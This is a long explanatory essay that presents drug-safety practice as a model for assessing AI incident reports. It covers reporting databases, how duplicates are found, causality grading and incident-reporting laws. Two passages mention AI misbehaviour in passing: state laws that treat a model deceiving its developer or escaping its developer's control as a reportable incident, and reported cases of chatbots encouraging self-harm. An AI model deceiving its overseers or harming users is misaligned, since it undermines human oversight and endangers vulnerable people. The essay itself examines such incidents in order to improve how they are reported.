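# Pharmacovigilance causality assessment as a model for weighing AI incident reports

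## Why case reports need weighing, in medicine and in AI

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harm after they go on sale. Much of its evidence comes from individual reports, in which a doctor, a relative or the manufacturer tells a government agency that a patient took a drug and something bad happened. Causality assessment means judging how likely it is that the drug caused the harm in that one case. The person who sent the report usually doesn't know whether the drug was responsible, because people fall ill for many reasons. A heart attack a week after the first tablet may have nothing to do with the drug.

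Reports of harm from artificial intelligence resemble medical case reports. For example, a man might talk to a chatbot for weeks and then attempt suicide, and the first public account might come from a lawsuit or a newspaper. This counts as an AI incident because someone alleges that an AI system led to the harm, and the allegation may be wrong. Medicine has been weighing claims like this for about sixty years and has a long published record of where its procedures fail. The idea of borrowing from medicine has entered mainstream policy discussion. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, includes adverse event reporting among its eight principles for AI policy.

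### Why medicines need reports after approval

A medicine's maker tests it in clinical trials before a regulator approves it for sale. Trials are good at showing whether a drug works and which side effects are common. But they run for a limited time, enrol too few people to reveal rare harms, and tend to exclude pregnant women, the very old and people with several illnesses, so the harms they miss turn up later, when the drug is in ordinary use.

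The systems for collecting reports grew out of one disaster. The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries later gave it to pregnant women for nausea. No trial had shown what it did to an unborn child. In December 1961 William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, published a letter of a few lines in *The Lancet*. McBride wrote that congenital abnormalities normally appeared in about 1.5% of babies, but that severe ones were appearing in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, and asked whether other readers had seen the same. The German paediatrician Widukind Lenz had come to the same suspicion a few weeks earlier. By the usual estimates, the drug harmed more than 10,000 children. McBride had only a handful of cases, but comparing them with the ordinary rate made them persuasive, and most people who report a harm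 cannot make that comparison.

Britain started its Yellow Card reporting scheme in 1964. The World Health Organization (WHO) set up its Programme for International Drug Monitoring in 1968 to pool reports from many countries, so that patterns too faint to see in one country might show up (WHO, *Regulation and Prequalification* pages). The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, a Swedish foundation, has run the programme's database, VigiBase, since 1978. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) data go back to 1969.

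These collections are now very large. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) compares four of them as they stood at the end of 2025, and the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) gives the size of a fifth. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026) gives a later count for the main American database, taken from the FDA's new public dashboard on the day it opened.

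| Database | What it covers | Reports | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VigiBase | WHO programme, over 160 countries | 42.4 million | 31 December 2025 | Panajotovikj and Mestres |
| EudraVigilance | Medicines authorised or in trials in the European Economic Area | over 31.2 million | 2025 annual report | EMA |
| FAERS | United States, mainly medicines | 26.3 million | 31 December 2025 | Panajotovikj and Mestres |
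| FAERS, on the FDA dashboard | United States, mainly medicines | 32.8 million | 11 March 2026 | Lakhan |
| VAERS | United States, vaccines | 2.7 million | 31 December 2025 | Panajotovikj and Mestres |
| JADER | Japan | 0.9 million | 31 December 2025 | Panajotovikj and Mestres |

EudraVigilance's 31.2 million reports concern about 17.9 million cases, because a follow-up on the same patient counts as another report. The two American figures differ by 6.5 million, far more than ten weeks of new reports could add, so they must cover different sets of records. When Panajotovikj and Mestres removed duplicates from their version, 20.3 million reports remained, and more than half were also in VigiBase.

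The reports are suspicions, so none of these figures is a count of people harmed by medicines. According to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *How to understand data on side effects*, analysis often finds no link between the medicine and the reported effect. The FDA warns that the reports in its own data are unverified, and that the patient's disease or another drug may have caused the effect.

### The basic terms, with one patient

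An invented patient can illustrate the definitions. A 60-year-old woman starts taking lisinopril, a common blood-pressure tablet, in January and develops a dry cough two weeks later.

The cough is an *adverse event*, a harmful occurrence after exposure to a product, whether or not the product caused it. SFDA, the Saudi drug regulator, presents its figures in *Descriptive report of Adverse Events (ADEs) Data in Saudi Arabia, 2026* (2026) with the same warning, that an event noted after the use of a medicine was not necessarily caused by it. Her doctor suspects the tablet and sends a form to the national agency. Because no study required the form and nobody asked for it, it is a *spontaneous report*. The doctor's suspicion also makes the cough a suspected *adverse reaction*, an event that someone thinks the product caused, and makes lisinopril the *suspect*. In an AI incident, the suspect would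 be a specific version and configuration of a particular system.

The cough raises two causal questions that people often confuse. The first is whether drugs like lisinopril can cause a dry cough. This is a question of *general causation*, and trials and decades of use show that they can. The second is whether the tablet caused this woman's cough. This is a question of *single-case causation*, and the general answer doesn't settle it, because it is January and she may have caught a cold. If anyone could be certain that the tablet caused her cough, it would follow that such tablets can cause coughs. But reports almost never give that kind of certainty, so agencies usually have to reach the general claim from many doubtful cases.

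Suppose she had taken the tablet when this class of drugs was new and doctors did not yet know about the cough. One form might have attracted little notice, but a dozen from doctors who did not know each other could have amounted to a *signal*, meaning information that suggests a new or changed causal link and deserves investigation. EMA similarly defines a signal as information on one or more reactions that a medicine may have caused and that warrant a closer look. SFDA (2026) adds that the link must be unknown or incompletely documented. By that definition, her cough is not a signal today, however sure her doctor may be that the tablet caused it, because the link is already well known.

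Few reports lead to a signal that regulators pursue. EudraVigilance received nearly 1.8 million reports in 2025 on medicines already on sale. EMA's staff examined 1,201 potential signals in detail that year, from this database and other sources such as the scientific literature. The agency's safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, 27 of which had come through national regulators.

The last term is *exposure*, which is how many people have taken lisinopril, or for how long. A thousand coughs would be alarming among 5,000 patients but unremarkable among ten million. As Lakhan points out, FAERS has no reliable data on how many people took each drug, so nobody can use it to calculate a rate of harm or rank drugs by risk.

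### Three collections of AI incidents

The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, is the closest AI counterpart to a drug-reporting system. Anyone may submit a report of a harm or near harm, and all reports on the same event are grouped under one incident number. In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) listed 148 new incident numbers for May to July 2026, ending at 1618. Atherton's February 2026 roundup had listed 108 for November 2025 to January 2026.

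Most submissions to the AIID are journalism, and which incidents are added in a given month depends heavily on what its editors have been reading. Manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo led Atherton to work backwards through the local press, and at least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern that small country. Atherton warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs. Incidents may also be added years late. An allegedly wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021, after a facial-recognition match, received its number in 2026. Many of the titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". These words are honest, but readers learn little from them about how strong the case against the AI system is.

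The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a second collection, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM), which relies very little on people filing reports. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Software then labels each group as an incident, if harm has occurred, or a hazard, if harm plausibly could occur. AIM showed about 18,935 entries when its newest were dated 10 November 2026.

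That day's entries varied widely. One concerns a fraudster who used ChatGPT to forge documents for a fake £154 million takeover bid. Another, a forecast that AI could eliminate 800,000 jobs in Germany over 15 years, was recorded as a hazard. A third concerns the airline Qantas's plan to cut 850 jobs and outsource the work. The software labelled this an incident on the grounds that AI had directly led to the job losses. That is a bold causal judgement, and the accompanying explanation does not consider whether Qantas would have outsourced the jobs anyway.

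The third collection is the AIAAIC Repository, whose name stands for "AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies". Charlie Pownall, a communications adviser, started it in 2019, and editors and volunteers compile it largely from press coverage. Because it includes controversies as well as harmful events, its total would not be comparable with the AIID's.

Drug reports mostly come from people much closer to the event than the sources of AI incident reports. Panajotovikj and Mestres, who excluded reports on COVID-19 vaccines, found that where the type of reporter is known, consumers account for 53.4% of reports in FAERS and physicians for 25.0%, while physicians account for 70.5% in Japan's database. A drug agency can often go back to that doctor or patient with questions. The editor of an AI incident database generally has an article, which is a secondhand account at best,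 and so far the law requires few AI companies to report anything. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that databases built on news coverage have too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or diffuse harms.

### What a raw count mixes together

It is tempting to treat the number of reports as a measure of danger. Both Abraham and colleagues and Mengesha and colleagues object that the number runs together three quantities: how often the product does harm each time someone uses it, how much people use it, and how ready they are to report. Roughly,

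reports = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms that people report.

Suppose a million people use a product in a year, it harms one in 1,000 of them, and one victim in 20 files a report. The database receives 50 reports. The next year it receives 100. Perhaps twice as many people used the product, or it became twice as dangerous, or a newspaper story led one victim in ten to file. Each explanation would call for a different response, but the count is 100 in all three cases. Real data are even harder to interpret, because some of the reports will concern events that the product didn't cause.

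Reports on COVID-19 vaccines make up 57.8% of all reports in VAERS, which has collected vaccine reports since 1990. The vaccination campaigns gave a new product to an enormous number of people within a couple of years, under intense public attention, so use and readiness to report rose together. The number of reports reaching FAERS each year nearly doubled between 2014 and 2022, from 1.2 to 2.4 million. Lakhan attributes the long rise to wider drug use, stricter duties on manufacturers and greater awareness, and warns against reading it as a rise in harm. Aspirin has 492,061 reports in Lakhan's tally, mostly because so many people take it.

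Readiness to report can change even when the rate of adverse events does not. The FDA lists media attention and class-action lawsuits among the causes, and a rise of this kind is called stimulated reporting. Lawyers file 2.5% of the FAERS reports whose source is known, a larger share than in VigiBase or JADER.

With AI incidents, all three quantities are changing at once, and the public has good figures for almost none of them. AIM grew 30%, from about 14,557 entries in late April 2026 to 18,935 in November. More harm per use could explain that growth, but so could more users or more journalists covering the subject. The OECD notes on the monitor's page that incidents have been getting more media attention while shrinking as a share of all AI news.

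A single entry can also represent anything from one harm to many thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, both individual suicides, and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six were individual cases, three were safety tests of chatbots, and three were composite accounts, including a company's statement about its users. Because of such composite accounts, the estimated number of harms for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025. The number of entries grew sixfold between the two years, while the estimated number of harms grew at least five-thousandfold. Most of that larger increase comes from the kind of document that happened to be added to the database.

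Drug-safety agencies have no formula for separating these quantities, so they work through four tasks in order. First, they record each case in enough detail that a stranger could assess it. Second, they grade how likely it is that the suspected drug caused the event. Third, they check whether the drug and the event appear together in their database more often than expected. Fourth, they combine the reports with trials and other studies, which also count the people who took the drug and came to no harm. AI incidents can go through the same sequence, but the first task is difficult because news stories seldom give the model version, let alone the full conversation.

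## Turning a report into a case that can be assessed

Before anyone judges whether a drug caused the reported harm, someone has to turn a phone call, an email or a half-completed form into a usable record. Drug companies follow the rules for this in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which took effect in the EU on 18 March 2026. Regulators and the drug industry agree on common technical standards through ICH, the International Council for Harmonisation.

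### The minimum for a valid report

A valid report needs an adverse event, a suspect drug, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. A person is identifiable if there is some evidence that they exist, so the patient's age or sex is enough and the reporter can stay anonymous. "A doctor in Leeds has a 60-year-old woman on lisinopril with a cough" would be valid, although nobody could assess it. "Twenty patients experienced a cough" would not be valid, because it doesn't tie a cough to any particular patient. A company's statement about its users, like the one in the AI Incident Database, would fail for the same reason.

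Under the guideline, a spontaneous report counts as a suspected reaction even if the reporter never mentions a cause. This makes it hard for the company to discard reports it finds unconvincing, which matters because the company has an interest in whether its drug is judged to have caused the event.

The company then decides how urgent the case is, based on whether it is serious and whether it is unexpected. A case is *serious* if the patient died, was at risk of dying, went into hospital or had to stay there longer, suffered lasting disability, or had a baby with a birth defect. Doctors can add other events that they judge comparably important. A case is *unexpected* if the drug's official product information doesn't describe an event of that kind or severity. Cases that are both serious and unexpected must reach the regulator within 15 calendar days. This period starts when anyone working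 for the company has all four minimum elements, and it restarts when new medically relevant information arrives.

The lisinopril cough is neither serious nor unexpected, so the report can wait. A report's urgency doesn't depend on whether the drug caused the event. A patient's death is serious even if the drug turns out to have played no part in it.

### Coding and follow-up

The company keeps the reporter's own words and codes them in MedDRA, a standard medical vocabulary, so that software can count similar events across millions of reports. "Can't stop hacking at night" might become "cough", but coding involves judgement, and another coder might choose "throat irritation". The company may add its own opinion of the case, as long as it labels the opinion as its own and keeps it separate from the reporter's account. A standard electronic format holds the reporter's words, the MedDRA terms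 and the company's opinion in separate fields. The European Medicines Agency's *Electronic reporting to EudraVigilance* (2026) lists this format, which has been mandatory since June 2022.

Each case also has a narrative, a plain account that a stranger could understand without other documents. Ideally, it describes events in the order they happened to the patient, which may differ from the order in which the company heard about them.

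A reviewer then checks whether the evidence supports the diagnosis, whether doctors ran the relevant tests, whether anyone considered other causes, and whether the timing is known. Reports often lack this information, so the company asks reporters specific questions, prioritizing cases that are both serious and unexpected. For the woman with the cough, it would ask when she took the first tablet, when the cough began, whether she had a cold, what else she was taking, and whether the cough went away after she stopped the tablets.

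Later stages depend on these answers. The right-hand column below adapts the list to AI for illustration.

| Recorded at intake | What depends on it later | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Dates of first dose and first symptom | Whether the timing fits | Dates of first use, of the outputs in question and of the harm |
| Product, dose and batch | What exactly the suspect is | Model version, operator's instructions, settings and tools |
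| What happened when the patient stopped or restarted | Whether the event followed the drug | What happened when use stopped, and saved inputs for running the system again |
| Other illnesses and medicines | Other possible causes | The person's history, other stresses, other software, human decisions |
| Coded event | Comparison with other reports | Category of harm |
| Patient and reporter details | Follow-up and removal of duplicates | Contact details, account, time of use |

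### Duplicates

The woman may report her cough to the manufacturer while her doctor reports it to the national agency, leaving two records of the same cough in the database. Duplicates also arise when several companies sell the same drug and each files a report on the same published case. Duplicates can make a harmless drug look suspicious. They can also hide a real problem, because duplicate reports about other drugs raise the background rate against which analysts compare the suspected drug.

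Estimates of how common duplicates are vary widely. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases*, a review of earlier studies, gives a rate of 2.5% for VigiBase reports from 2000 to 2010, with higher rates for fatal cases (5%) and cases from the medical literature (11%). In the American database, 28 of 141 cases of a well-known reaction, a fall in blood platelets after quinine, were duplicates. Striking cases are probably duplicated more often because more people write about them.

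Duplicate reports are hard to spot because their details often differ. In *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* (Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025), FDA staff hand-checked 2,297 reports that the agency had used in 12 safety reviews. They found that 901 of the reports (39%) belonged to 237 sets of duplicates, the largest of which had 21 reports of one case. Only 16% of sets matched on all seven fields compared (age, sex, country, suspect drugs, other drugs, seriousness and coded events), and only 29% matched on the coded events. The reports were a convenience sample, and the share of duplicates ranged from none to 94% between reviews, so the 39% isn't an estimate for the whole database.

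The narratives were more alike than the coded fields. On a scale where 1 means the same wording, the median similarity was 0.87 for duplicates and 0.48 for random pairs of other reports. But it was 0.67 for unrelated reports within the same safety review, so similar text doesn't prove that two reports are duplicates either.

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre does this matching by computer. Its method, vigiMatch, gives more weight to rare coincidences. Suppose that a fraction *p* of all reports mention a certain drug. Two reports of the same case will both mention it with a probability of about *p*, ignoring mistakes, while two unrelated reports will both mention it with a probability of *p* × *p*. So

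probability of the match if same case ÷ probability if unrelated ≈ *p* ÷ *p*² = 1/*p*.

If one report in 10,000 mentions the drug, a match multiplies the odds that two reports are duplicates by about 10,000. If one in 20 mentions it, as might happen with a common painkiller, a match multiplies the odds by only 20. The real method also uses each country's own reporting rates for drugs and events, and it subtracts points for mismatches, with fewer subtracted for events than for drugs because coders disagree about events more often.

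Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026) tested the newest version of the duplicate-detection method in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*. Of the pairs of drug reports it flagged, 54% were true duplicates, compared with 41% for an older method. It found between 40% and 86% of the known drug duplicates, depending on which agency supplied them. So even a specialist centre with decades of practice misses many duplicates and flags many pairs that aren't duplicates.

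### News stories as case reports

Most public AI incident records start with journalism. When a drug company learns of a harm from a newspaper or a lawsuit, it has to record the harm and, if it is reportable, handle it as a spontaneous report. Under the guideline, second-hand accounts count as incomplete, and companies should try to verify them.

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (2026), a review in *JMIR Mental Health* (corresponding author Alexandre Hudon, Université de Montréal), illustrates how incomplete such accounts are. The reviewers searched Google News for stories about people who had a psychiatric crisis after using a chatbot. They screened 214 articles and kept 71, which described 36 distinct cases, about two articles per case on average.

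The review gives most of its numbers by article, so readers can easily count the same case more than once, which duplicate detection is meant to prevent. According to the abstract, suicide was the outcome in 35 of 61 "cases" with complete coding. But there were only 36 cases altogether, so the 61 must be articles, and the number of separate deaths could be much lower than 35. Similarly, 19 of 21 articles about minors described a fatal outcome, but a few heavily covered lawsuits could produce that pattern.

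Much of the information an assessor would want was missing. The time between chatbot use and the crisis was unknown in 25 of 61 articles. In 38 of 71, the person's psychiatric history was unknown or the article didn't report it. Only four of the 71 mentioned any alternative explanation. The main evidence was chat logs or screenshots in 34 of 61 articles, family testimony in eight, a legal complaint in seven, and police or medical records in one.

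A chat log can show word for word what the chatbot produced and when, whereas a doctor often has to take the patient's word that she swallowed the tablet. Drug reports, however, tend to have stronger medical evidence. Another problem is that someone chose which pages of the logs to release, and lawyers may have been involved, since 42 of the 45 articles with information on legal action referred to a lawsuit. ChatGPT featured in 51 of the 71 articles, but the product has run on many different models, so its name doesn't identify the suspected model.

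### What AI reporting forms ask for

A good form could fill some of these gaps, and several now exist. The European Commission has published two templates under the EU's AI Act, one for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, and one for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* dates the general-purpose template to 4 November 2025. The OECD issued a common framework with 29 criteria in February 2025. Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase proposed standard components the same year for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University.

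*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these approaches and offers its own template. Its account of the European Commission's form mentions serial numbers and firmware versions, so it appears to describe the *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025). That form has separate boxes for the date of the incident, the date of detection and the date the "manufacturer" realised it had to report. The word "manufacturer" probably comes from the EU's form for medical-device incidents, which has a very similar layout.

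The forms treat causality differently. The Commission's form has two open questions, "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and leaves the definitive answer to a final report. Letting the answer develop over time is sensible, but the wording of the first question implies that something did go wrong. A chatbot might work as designed and still contribute to a suicide, or it might malfunction when the person would have died anyway. Under the OECD framework, the reporter says whether the system was a direct cause or a contributing factor, both of which give it some part in the harm, and can add overreliance, intentional misuse or human error.

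Sidhu and colleagues are more careful about this in their own template. Reporters describe what the system did in one box, where they are told to avoid causal explanations, and list suspected contributing factors in a later box. The drug rule similarly separates the reporter's account from the company's opinion. Reporters also mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, which would have been useful in the news stories.

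An assessor would still struggle with a completed template. It has a required field for the model version and an optional one for the deployment configuration, including the system's autonomy and its links to other tools. But it has no field for the conversation, the activity log or the operator's hidden instructions to the model. It records when the incident started but not when the person began using the system. The end date is when the system returned to normal functioning, so there is no obvious place to record that the person recovered after giving up the chatbot. Other causes are covered by a few tick-boxes, such as "user behaviour" and "external factors", with no prompt about illness or events in the person's life.

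Their monitoring guidelines do say that companies should record inputs, outputs, version identifiers and configuration, but the form doesn't include all of this. The Commission's approach covers software versions, and CSET's would add system cards and model cards. Those documents describe a model as its developer released it, and the settings on the day of an incident may have been different. The OECD puts more weight on how and where people were using the system. The comparison doesn't indicate that any of the three collects the full log.

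Some of these omissions are understandable, because a member of the public can't be expected to know a model's version number. Yet the template by Sidhu and colleagues makes the version compulsory, with no "unknown" option, and also requires the reporter's full name. Drug forms avoid this problem by requiring only a few details and leaving the rest to follow-up. An AI form could similarly require only the product, the account, the approximate time and what happened. The developer could then look up the version, settings and transcript, if it had kept them.

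### Who has to report AI incidents

Definitions of an AI incident differ. The AI Incident Database accepts an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, which is close to the idea of a suspicion in drug safety. The OECD and EU AI Act definitions are stricter, since both require that the system "directly or indirectly" lead to harm. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

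| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national market surveillance authorities | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Main high-risk rules postponed to December 2027 or later |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | In force |
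| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to a state office | 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 requires a provider to report a serious incident immediately once it has established a "causal link" between its system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and in any event within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. For a death, suspicion of a link is enough. These thresholds are low, but an event counts as a serious incident only if the AI system led to it, so a provider that sees no connection can conclude that it has nothing to report. A drug company in the same position would have to process the case as soon as it had the four minimum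 elements. Article 73 does protect evidence, because a provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

It is unclear when the Article 73 reporting duty starts. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2028 to other high-risk systems. But the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, describes the postponement as covering sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, and the Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. The reporting duty may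 therefore already apply, although the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not. Few providers are likely to report under Article 73 before December 2027. The requirement that high-risk systems keep automatic logs is also postponed.

The reporting rules are clearer for general-purpose models. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, sets a first deadline of two days for critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harms. It also calls for an analysis of the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them, which is closer to what an assessor needs than most of the templates are.

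California and New York define a "critical safety incident" the same way. The definition covers death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or after a developer loses control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A single suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would not normally fit any of these categories, so most of the 36 cases in the news review would fall outside both state laws.

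### Near misses and the burden of reporting

California's deception clause is unusual because it applies even when nobody has been hurt, whereas the EU's definition mostly requires actual harm. Dixon and Frase want a broader duty that covers near misses and all incidents, whatever their severity. Experience in other industries supports them. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk fields routinely collect near misses, and that AI has no widely used equivalent. Some harms also look trivial one at a time and become serious only in aggregate, so a severity threshold would hide them.

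The main objections are noise and the cost of having people read the reports. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms and widening it after regular reviews, because schemes with very inclusive criteria have sometimes buried the useful reports. They cite an estimate that handling mandatory cybersecurity reports will cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits probably far exceed this. They also doubt that a legal duty guarantees compliance, since there is evidence that reporting rates are low even where vaccine reactions must be reported. Overlapping laws add to the work. In finance, for example, companies already report major computer incidents under separate EU rules, but A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that the draft would require an extra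 AI report only where fundamental rights are involved.

Bommasani and colleagues propose pairing mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. There is some evidence that developers' own monitoring would miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

Drug regulators have a compromise on near misses that could suit both camps. If a pharmacist catches a wrong prescription before it reaches a patient, the drug company records the error. It sends an individual report only where local rules require one, and that report doesn't need an identifiable patient. Otherwise, the company discusses such errors in its periodic safety report. An AI developer could likewise keep full logs of near misses, report the totals and patterns at intervals, and save the 15-day reports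 for cases in which somebody may have been harmed.

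## Judging whether a drug caused one patient's reaction

Suppose the woman with the cough and her doctor answer all the follow-up questions. She took her first lisinopril tablet on 8 January and began coughing on 22 January. She had no fever or runny nose, doesn't smoke and takes no other medicines. Her chest X-ray was clear. Her doctor heard the cough, took her off the tablets and found three weeks later that the cough had gone. An assessor at the company or the agency now has a fairly good case file and must decide how likely it is that the tablets caused the cough.

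Lane, Hutchinson and colleagues (1986), in *A Bayesian Approach to Causality Assessment*, say a drug caused an event if the event would not have happened as and when it did without the drug, even if the patient's illness was also necessary. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the patient without the drug, and there is no good laboratory test for drug causation, so assessors have to rely on indirect evidence.

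### The evidence inside a case

Timing can rule out a drug as the cause of a reaction. If the woman had been coughing since Christmas, the tablets she started on 8 January could not have caused the cough, though they might have made it worse. The length of time between taking the drug and the reaction also matters. Two weeks is a plausible interval for a cough from this kind of drug, but an hour is too short for a tablet to cause a tumour that shows up on a scan.

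*Dechallenge* means stopping the drug and seeing whether the event subsides. There is no control group, so the patient might have recovered anyway. Many coughs from colds, for example, go away within three weeks whether or not the patient stops taking a drug. If the doctor treated the cough at the same time, recovery is even weaker evidence that the drug caused it. Some harms, such as birth defects, are permanent, so a patient's failure to recover isn't always evidence that the drug didn't cause the harm.

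*Rechallenge* means giving the drug again, and it is usually the strongest evidence that a single case can provide. Suppose the woman's cough goes away, she restarts the tablets at the same dose, and two weeks later she is coughing again. A cold could explain this only if she had caught two, each soon after starting the tablets. If the cough stays away, that counts against the tablets. Doctors won't knowingly risk repeating a reaction that nearly killed someone, so many reports have no deliberate rechallenge. But reports sometimes contain similar evidence because the patient restarted the drug by mistake or had the same reaction to it years earlier.

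A drug is also more suspect if the event got worse on a higher dose or a blood test found a toxic level of the drug. The absence of such evidence often means little, because many reactions happen at ordinary doses. LiverTox, the US National Institutes of Health's reference work on liver injury from drugs, notes that drug levels rarely help with the unpredictable kind of liver injury.

Ruling out other causes is often the hardest part. People take medicines because they are ill, and the illness may produce the same symptoms as the drug. Assessors also have to distinguish causes from risk factors. Women get this kind of cough more often than men, but being a woman doesn't cause it, so a patient's sex isn't an alternative explanation. If anything, being a woman makes it slightly more likely that the tablets caused the cough.

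Objective confirmation is a test result, or an observation by someone qualified, showing that the event took place. The doctor heard the cough, which rules out a mistaken or invented complaint but is not evidence that the tablets caused it.

Earlier reports of the same reaction are evidence that the drug can cause it (general causation), so they also affect how a single case is judged. If doctors already know that a drug can cause a cough, it is more believable that it caused this patient's cough. This is reasonable, but it makes the drug seem a less likely cause in the first few cases of an unknown reaction, which are the cases a safety agency most needs to notice.

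### The WHO-UMC categories

Assessors have many methods for turning this evidence into a grade. According to *Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* (Manjhi, Singh and Kumar, 2024), the two most common are the WHO-UMC system and the Naranjo scale, and no method is accepted as the gold standard. WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre developed the WHO-UMC system in consultation with the national centres in WHO's monitoring programme.

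The assessor puts each case into one of six categories. The table combines the criteria that Manjhi and colleagues list with the definitions in *Adverse Reaction Reporting* (2013) by Medsafe, New Zealand's drug regulator.

| Category | Timing | Disease or other drugs as the explanation | Stopping and restarting the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Cannot explain the event | Event subsided on stopping, and returned on restarting if rechallenge was appropriate |
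| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely to explain it | Event subsided on stopping; no rechallenge needed |
| Possible | Reasonable | Could also explain it | Information may be missing or unclear |
| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable | Plausible explanation | No requirement |
| Conditional | The assessor needs more data, or is still examining them | | |
| Unassessable | The data are insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can add to them or check them | | |

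A "certain" case must also involve a recognisable effect of the drug or a clearly identifiable medical event, which excludes vague complaints such as tiredness. Medsafe requires rechallenge (giving the drug again) only "if it was appropriate", so a case can be "certain" without it.

*Revised World Health Organization (WHO)’s causality assessment of adverse events following immunization*, a critique of WHO's rules for vaccines, explains that the middle of the scale depends mainly on timing and rival explanations. If the interval between dose and event is reasonable, the case is "probable" when nothing else accounts for the event and "possible" when something else could. If the interval makes a link improbable, the case is "unlikely".

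The woman's cough would be rated "probable" because it began a plausible time after she started the tablets, her doctor found no infection or other drug that could explain it, and it went away after she stopped taking them. If she'd had a heavy cold that week, the rating would be "possible". If the cough returned when she restarted the tablets, most assessors would probably raise the rating to "certain", because a dry cough is a recognised effect of this class of drug.

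"Conditional" is a temporary label for a case that is waiting for information, and "unassessable" is for one where the information will never arrive. Neither counts in the drug's favour, whereas "unlikely" does. It can be harder to tell these cases from "possible" ones. If the doctor never wrote back about whether the cough cleared up, the agency could label the case "possible" under the definitions, because a "possible" case may lack information about stopping the drug. It could also label the case "conditional" while it chases the doctor for an answer.

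Pharmacologists classify this method as global introspection, meaning that an expert considers all the facts together and reaches a verdict without a scoring rule. The table contains no instructions for trading one criterion off against another. It doesn't specify how improbable a cold has to be before it is "unlikely" to explain the cough, or how to judge a case where the timing is perfect but the cough only half clears up. Mouton, Mehta and colleagues note in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (2017) that the guidance is intentionally non-explicit, so the assessor has to settle such questions.

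This flexibility lets an expert consider any relevant fact, including ones that no questionnaire would cover. Portugal's national system still works this way. But an outsider sees the verdict without the reasoning. Mouton and colleagues quote an old criticism of global introspection as "neither reproducible, valid, nor accountable". Lane and colleagues similarly object that a typical case involves too many uncertain facts for anyone to weigh them all at once and stay consistent with their own opinions about each.

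### The Naranjo scale

Claudio Naranjo and colleagues at the University of Toronto published their scale in 1981 to make grading more uniform. The assessor answers ten questions and adds up the points. The full scoring here comes from LiverTox, with the questions slightly reworded.

| | Question | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Have earlier, conclusive reports described this reaction? | +1 | 0 | 0 |
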